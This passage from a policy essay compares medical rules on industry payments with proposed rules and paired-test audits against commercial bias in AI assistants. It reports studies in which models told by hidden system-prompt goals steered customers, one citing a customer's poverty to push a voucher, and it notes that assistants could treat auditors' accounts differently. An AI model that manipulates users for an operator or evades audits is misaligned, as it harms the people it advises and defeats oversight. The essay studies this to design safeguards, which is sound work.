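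Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, or that feedback, penalties and social norms reduce its harmful effects. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that many of the favourable experiments are unrealistic. They argue that disclosure works best in the laboratory when the adviser is obviously lying on purpose. A doctor who sincerely prefers a sponsor's drug gives a patient no such clue. The objection is reasonable, but Cain is defending his own earlier finding, and the experiment behind it, in which people guessed the value of coins, is also very different from medical practice.

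The Massachusetts results do not necessarily contradict the coin experiment. The advisers in the experiment could not give up their conflict of interest and could change only their advice, whereas a doctor embarrassed by a published payment can refuse the next one. Disclosure may therefore work better when it discourages advisers from taking money than when it relies on the people they advise to correct for bias.

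### Restricting payments or disclosing them

*Gifts and influence* (King and Bearman, 2017) is one of the most direct comparisons of gift bans and disclosure. Some American states had banned gifts from drug companies, others required only disclosure, and most had neither rule. The study followed newly marketed psychiatric drugs across these states and found that disclosure was associated with a significantly smaller reduction in prescribing than gift bans or limits were.

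King and Bearman also addressed the concern that doctors who see less marketing will miss useful new drugs. When a relatively beneficial drug came to market in states that banned gifts, doctors' colleagues took over some of the influence of sales representatives. King and Bearman consider colleagues a less biased source.

A study of opioid prescribing at teaching hospitals gives a less clear answer. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, a 2026 review, reports these results from Eisenberg and colleagues (2020):

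| Hospital policy | Change in opioids prescribed |
|---|---|
| Ban on sales representatives | −4.7% |
| Disclosure requirement | −2.5% |
| At least three of four restrictions | −3.0% |
| All four restrictions | −8.8% |

The four restrictions covered gifts and meals, speaking and consulting fees, sales representatives' access, and disclosure. The estimate for a ban on representatives is larger than the one for disclosure, but it is less certain and not statistically significant by the usual standard, so the figures do not establish that a ban works better. They suggest that a full set of rules works better than either a ban or disclosure alone, which fits the pattern across Larkin's hospitals.

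Comparing the 8.7 per cent relative fall at the hospitals in Larkin's study with the 4 per cent fall in Massachusetts would be a misleading way to rank the rules, because the first figure is for a drug's share of its class and the second is for the number of prescriptions. The studies also covered different periods and different doctors.

The larger problem is that hospitals chose their own policies, and one that restricts sales visits may also start encouraging generics or change its list of preferred drugs. If those changes accounted for 0.7 of the 1.67 points, the restrictions would have caused a fall of only about 1 point. Matching doctors by their past prescribing does not solve this, because the other changes could begin at the same time as the restrictions.

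There are still good reasons to think the restrictions had some effect. The hospitals in Larkin's study introduced them at different times, so a single national event is unlikely to explain the results. Many of the medical schools in the gift study did not choose their policies, and state gift laws applied to doctors whether or not their hospitals wanted them. But states choose their laws, and those that ban gifts may differ from those that only require disclosure. The evidence that limits on gifts and contact reduce prescribing of promoted drugs is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so more effectively than disclosure.

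Less prescribing of promoted drugs is not always better for patients. In *No Free Lunch?*, Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2024) studied payments to doctors for an important class of cardiovascular drugs. To partly avoid the problem of hospitals choosing their own rules, they used the effect of teaching hospitals' policies on payments to some doctors outside those hospitals. After using clinical data to account for other obstacles to good prescribing, they estimated that the payments benefited consumers. This can happen if doctors would otherwise prescribe too little of a useful drug.

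## Which rules would carry over to AI assistants

The cases so far differ most in who enforces the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own promises about advertising and can change them. Regulators mainly ask search engines to label ads. In medicine, an accreditor can withdraw its approval of a course provider, and a hospital can stop sales representatives from buying its doctors lunch. Assistants could have rules like those in medicine, but some of those rules depend on features of courses that conversations lack.

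### How an assistant differs from a course

The company that writes an assistant's answers may also sell the ads beside them. ACCME does not accredit advertising agencies that work for drug makers, however good their courses might be. It lets a medical society that runs courses rent exhibition stands to drug makers, but the income from the stands does not automatically affect the lectures. Ad revenue could automatically affect an assistant's answers if the company uses revenue to choose between versions of its model.

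Dozens or hundreds of doctors see the same slides, and any of them can complain. An assistant's answer usually has one reader, who does not know what the assistant told anyone else. According to NYU Stern, people ask billions of highly personal questions a day, too many to review by hand.

A recorded course also stays the same after review, whereas a company can retrain its model the following week without telling anyone. A review every four years, like ACCME's, would be out of date almost immediately.

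Commercial bias is much easier to test for in an AI assistant than in a medical course. A model can answer the same question thousands of times with and without a commercial incentive, whereas a lecturer cannot repeat a talk to the same doctors to see what difference a drug company's grant makes. The test of course bias outlined earlier would take specialists about 5,600 hours, while a useful test of an assistant needs a couple of thousand answers, which software can collect and largely score.

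### The medical rules one by one

| Medical rule | Equivalent for an assistant | Entry points it would close | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell treatments may not run courses | Companies that sell products or ads may not run assistants | All of them | Fails as a ban; could decide who may claim independence |
| Companies may not influence planning, speakers, delivery or evaluation | Sponsors may not influence training, system prompts, sources, tools or releases | System prompt, data feed, tool results, training | Yes, if it also covers the maker's own sales staff |
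| Pooled funding (proposed in 2007, not adopted) | Advertisers pay into a common fund | None directly; removes the reward for favouring one sponsor | Fails for ads |
| Speakers declare their ties | The maker declares who pays it | None; makes payments visible | With changes |
| No marketing during an online lesson | No ads during a conversation | Ads beside or inside the answer | Yes, at a high price |
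| Outside accreditation | An independent body tests the assistant | Whichever ones it tests | With changes |

Taken literally, the rule on who may teach would ban several of the largest assistants, because Google sells ads, Amazon sells the goods its assistant recommends, and ACCME does not accept a firewall between a seller and its subsidiary. It would also take free assistants away from people who value them. A narrower version could work. ACCME allows drug companies to give talks but refuses to accredit them. An airline could likewise offer an assistant as long as it did not call the advice independent.

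The rule on decisions carries over best. For an assistant, the decisions to protect are what to reward in training, what to write in the system prompt, which sources and tools to use, how to rank the results, and which version to release. ACCME's wording excludes the owners and employees of the outside company, but for assistants it also needs to cover the maker's own sales staff. The maker already knows what Airline S pays, so its sales staff could favour the airline without being asked.

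Pooled funding would remove the reward for pleasing a particular sponsor. But advertisers pay to win customers, so an airline would have no reason to support a fund that might never show its ad. A flat fee per sale would help a little. If an assistant's maker earned $2 on every sale instead of a percentage, it would have no reason to favour expensive boots, but it would still have a reason to favour shops in the scheme because it would earn nothing from the others.

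Declaring financial ties should be easier for an assistant's maker than for a lecturer, since its accounts already show who pays it. But OpenAI has tens of thousands of advertisers, so if it disclosed every tie to users, notices would appear under many shopping answers and people would soon ignore them. It would be better to list all ties in a public register for journalists, rivals and auditors, and to show the user a specific notice only where the maker earns money from that recommendation. The register might also discourage some payments, as the Massachusetts law seems to have done with payments to doctors.

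A ban on ads during a conversation would be simple to write and would end ChatGPT's present ad format, but it would not address commissions, data feeds or training, where payment is harder to see. OpenAI already applies a partial ban. Its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, describe safeguards for "sensitive user contexts". Snyder, in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, a paper for the NAI, an advertising trade body, objects that related terms such as "emotionally reliant contexts" are too loose for so much to depend on them. An outside body could define these terms.

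Accreditation gives ACCME power because doctors often need credits from accredited providers, but nobody currently needs an accredited AI assistant. A law could require accreditation, or large buyers such as hospitals and schools could insist on it. The accreditor would also have to test the assistants' answers rather than rely on companies' descriptions of their procedures. ACCME's 2008 audit relied on such descriptions and was inconclusive.

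### Seven rules for an assistant

Adapting the rules that transfer, and filling the gaps they leave, gives a set like this:

1. The model that writes the answer receives no information about payments and no instruction to favour a sponsor.
2. The company does not use revenue, ad clicks or time spent to train the model or to choose which version to release.
3. The people who train models, choose sources and approve releases do not report to anyone with a sales target, and their bonuses do not depend on sales.
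4. The rules cover every payment linked to an answer, including commissions and the earnings of outside tools, and they bind operators that build on the model.
5. The company tells users when it earns money from a recommendation, and publishes a register of the companies that pay it.
6. The company keeps records of the model version, instructions, sources, rankings and tool calls behind its answers.
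7. An outside auditor compares the answers with payment on and off, and publishes the results.

**Keeping payment data from the model** would rule out ads that the model writes into its replies. The rule would need an exception for the button that lets users ask ChatGPT about an ad, since the model then reads the advertiser's material. The exception could cover only that conversation, with nothing saved for later ones.

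The most serious objection is that a model with no information about payments cannot truthfully tell users whether anyone is paying for a recommendation. The app would have to add that information after the model has finished its response. *NaiAD* (2026), a paper on ad insertion, argues that controlling the useful and commercial parts of a response separately provides "a verifiable mechanism for compliance". But the paper also calls for ads to stay "organically embedded" in the text, which would make them harder for users to recognise.

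**Keeping revenue out of training and releases.** In the earlier example, a vaguer version of ChatGPT earned $16,650 more per million answers than a version that gave firm recommendations. A company that followed this rule would have to give up that money if the firmer version served users better. It could still use revenue to set prices and decide how many ads to show.

A team that cannot use revenue as a measure may choose a substitute that rises with it, such as how often people come back. Some of these substitutes also reflect good answers, so a rule cannot simply ban them all. The auditor would need to see the full list of measures and check what each one rewards.

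Markey (2026) proposed a narrower commitment in January in letters to OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, asking them not to make commercial agreements that would influence training in ways that could steer users towards particular products "without clear disclosure". A company could keep that commitment and still release whichever version of its model earned the most, because that requires no agreement with a sponsor.

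**Separating the staff.** Separate teams cost money and slow decisions, and a company with 20 employees may not be able to manage them. In a company of any size, both teams ultimately report to the chief executive, so separation needs support from other rules. For example, the company could write down its reasons for each release and show them to the auditor.

**Covering commissions, tools and operators.** A rule that applied only to ChatGPT would miss the companies that build on its models. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money was choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. With no hidden goal in the system prompt, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the system prompt told it to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack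 of money as a reason to take the voucher.

Fourteen of the 15 models pursued such goals. Across the nine open-weight models, replies pushed the operator's choice 13.9 per cent of the time without a goal and 54.1 per cent of the time with one. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed it in at most 2.1 per cent of replies under any of the instructions. A maker can therefore enforce part of this rule by training its model to resist such goals, but this would also hinder a shop with an honest reason to promote its own products.

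Tools are harder to cover because the assistant's maker often cannot see what tool owners earn. Pouryousef and colleagues found that the owners themselves inserted most of the ads the researchers could trace, so a standard adopted only by advertising networks would reach few tools. Tool directories could remove owners whose links contain undeclared affiliate codes.

**Telling users.** Companies may offer disclosure in place of the other rules because it requires little of them. The FTC's latest proposal, a draft policy statement on AI systems that suppress accuracy, could encourage this. The FTC published it on 1 July, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy*. The draft grew out of a presidential order about developers who alter outputs to satisfy state laws, not out of concern about advertising. But Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy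 prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that companies could comply by repeatedly and conspicuously telling users that the system puts other objectives first. If the FTC applied the same reasoning to sponsors, a company could sell its recommendations if it disclosed this to users in the same way.

The advertising industry's own standard is higher in one respect, since Snyder would judge a label by whether users actually understand that the content is sponsored. Snyder argues that affiliate deals need the same clarity as ads, and calls for a "clear and verifiable separation" between what an assistant recommends and what companies have paid it to show. In screenshots from May, a link explaining ChatGPT's ads appeared under a Volkswagen ad but not under a Hilton one, so even a simple disclosure needs checking.

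The main objection to keeping records is privacy. An archive of people's conversations about illness or debt would be dangerous if it leaked, and giving an auditor access would add to the risk. The company could keep the technical records for every answer but delete the user's words on its normal schedule. It could keep everything for the auditor's own test questions. Maier and colleagues stored every reply in their experiments, which let them score the same replies again with different judges and see how much the results depended on the choice of judge.

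An outside auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for assessing the safety of advanced AI, recommends that audit firms avoid depending on any one client for a material share of their revenue. It also recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. Suitable people may be hard to find, because many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that make it.

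Pooled funding makes sense for auditors, even though it fails for ads. The maker of every large assistant could pay a levy into a fund, and a regulator or an independent board could choose the auditor and pay it from that fund. The makers would not like this, but unlike advertisers, they would not need anything in return.

The auditor also needs a way to stop a company from passing an audit by withholding information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that the law require companies to share what an auditor needs, and that auditors be free to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding.

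Lawmakers have proposed compulsory outside checks on AI models. In *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta face 10 proposed NYC AI bills*, Rijo (2026) reported in October that a draft New York City law would impose a $25,000 penalty for each sale of a model without outside validation or a human shut-down switch. OpenAI has endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A safety review might not test for commercial bias, so a law would have to require that test specifically.

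### How many answers a paired test needs

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) points out that American, European and Chinese rules prohibit manipulation without specifying how to measure it. The usual commercial experiment measures whether a version of an assistant sells more. This does not show whether the assistant manipulates people, since sales may rise whether it found them better hotels or talked them into worse ones.

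A paired test measures the bias directly. The auditor first decides how small a bias the test should be able to find. Let p₁ be the share of answers that recommend the sponsor with payment off, and p₂ the share with payment on. The number of answers needed in each arm, meaning under each condition, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so that if payment has no effect, the test will wrongly report one about 5 per cent of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, which is its chance of detecting a true difference of the chosen size. For a rise from 20 to 25 per cent:

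n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

Detecting a rise from 20 to 21 per cent takes about 25,600 answers in each arm. That is about 25 times as many as a five-point rise would take, because the number of answers needed grows with the square of how much smaller the difference is.

Suppose the auditor asks 1,090 questions about flights under each condition. The assistant recommends Airline S 218 times (20 per cent) with payment off and 273 times (25 per cent) with payment on. The estimated commercial bias is 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.5 to 8.5.

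Even if the assistant had recommended Airline S 218 times in both arms, the auditor could not have ruled out bias, because the interval would run from about −3.4 to +3.4 points. If each extra recommendation costs a traveller $700, a bias of one point would cost a million travellers $7 million in total, so the larger test can be worth running.

Several details can spoil the result:

- **The questions.** Both arms should use the same ones, and they should cover many routes and kinds of traveller. A thousand answers about Mumbai reveal little about Madrid.
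- **The number of sponsors.** An auditor who tests 50 sponsors at the 5 per cent level should expect two or three false alarms even if payment never has any effect. Reducing the level to 0.1 per cent for each sponsor fixes this, but raises the number of answers from 1,090 to about 2,370 in each arm.
- **The scoring.** Models that judge the replies can disagree widely, so people should check a sample of the verdicts.
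- **A known positive.** The auditor should also run a version with a blunt instruction to favour a sponsor. If the test finds no bias there, the test is broken. This check could have caught the faults that made models look unbiased in the first attempt to repeat the flight-booking test.

Liu built a version of this test for travel assistants. A simulated traveller considers the same package twice, once after a message from a model given commission information and once after a plain factual description. In 143 such pairs, the message from the model with commission information raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points when one model simulated the traveller. When another model simulated the traveller, the rise was 3.50 points, which was not statistically significant.

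Liu then ran a supplementary test of 270 pairs with the second model. Eight travellers accepted only after the commission-aware message, and none accepted only after the plain description. If the two messages were equally persuasive, each of those eight would have been equally likely to accept only after either one, and the chance of all eight accepting after the same message would be 2 × (½)⁸, or 0.8 per cent. The result is statistically significant, but an auditor should fix the number of pairs in advance, because extending a test after a disappointing result makes false alarms more likely.

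The test needs relatively few pairs because each simulated traveller's decision follows a fixed rule, which leaves less room for chance. Liu also chose travellers who were close to changing their minds, so the 7.69 points would not apply to travellers in general. A bigger problem is that the plain description used for comparison contains no sales language, so the difference combines the effect of the commission with the effect of any persuasive writing. The right comparison is the same assistant with only the commission removed.

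### Why outsiders need the company's help

Anyone can collect thousands of answers from a public assistant, but the test also needs answers from the same assistant without commercial incentives. None of the obvious substitutes is good enough. Claude uses a different model from ChatGPT, last month's ChatGPT may differ in many ways from this month's, and a paid plan may use a different model from the free one. Free users of ChatGPT can turn ads off, which makes a partial test possible, but any commissions and data feeds would continue with ads off.

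Airline S could run a partial test by pausing its ads in alternate weeks. But it could not stop its rivals' payments, and it would have little reason to publish evidence that it had bought better recommendations.

Most outside auditors of online platforms have limited access to the systems they study, which *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) attributes to legal limits and a lack of cooperation from the platforms. Qiu and Mei write that outsiders usually cannot obtain the document indexes and ranking scores that would reveal a paid advantage.

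Another approach is to look for signs of payment in the conversations themselves. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to recognise replies that exploited a customer's distress, lack of money or other disclosed circumstances to push an option. Given only the reply, the programs were right 79 per cent of the time on a sample in which half the replies were exploitative. Detecting such replies in real conversations would be much harder. If 1 per cent of replies were exploitative, every 10,000 replies would include 100 exploitative ones. A program that made errors at the same rate on both kinds would flag 79 of those 100 and 2,079 of the other 9,900, so fewer than 4 per cent of its flags would be correct.

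Showing that the operator caused an assistant to push an option is even harder, because models sometimes do this without any instruction. When the system prompt told the assistant to hide its goal, the programs scored 53 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50. Training them on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84 per cent, so the method could help auditors decide which assistants to examine, but it would not measure how much payment had changed the recommendations.

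The company therefore has to provide a switch that removes payment from the system prompt, the ranking and the choice of tools without changing anything else. The auditor should use the technical records to confirm this. If the switch turned off the ad box but left a commission in the ranking score, both arms of the test would contain the same bias, so the test would miss it.

### What a single test misses

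A result applies only to the version tested. Maier and colleagues measured a sponsored rate of 45 per cent for GPT-4o, whereas the original flight-booking study implied about 71 per cent. They think the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model it offered under that name. They could no longer use two of the original study's four OpenAI models, so researchers in their position could not check those results. A company under audit should keep a working copy of each version it releases.

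A switch also cannot remove a bias that the model learned in training, so the bias would be present in both arms. Comparing the released version with the versions the company rejected might reveal the bias, if the company kept them.

Memory causes a similar difficulty. Qiu and Mei warn that a brand preference stored in an assistant's memory can affect later conversations indefinitely. If Airline S paid in March and the assistant saved a note that the user likes Airline S, switching off payment in June would not delete the note. The test therefore needs some accounts never exposed to paid influence.

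A company could also recognise the auditor's accounts and treat them differently. Unannounced tests from ordinary accounts and questions based on what real users ask would make that riskier.

A permanent comparison group would solve several of these problems. The company would switch payment off for a random 1 per cent of new users and leave it off. Suppose 100,000 travellers a day each ask one question about routes that Airline S flies. About 1,000 of them would be in the group without payment. The figure for the other 99,000 would be so precise that the company would need only about 12,700 answers from the smaller group to detect a rise from 20 to 21 per cent. It would have those in 13 days, and could repeat the calculation after every release.

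The auditor would need only the totals for each group, not the conversations. Giving up 1 per cent of advertising revenue would cost a company that earns $1 billion a year from ads about $10 million a year. Users in the group would see no ads, and the company would have continuing evidence for a promise it now asks everyone to take on trust.
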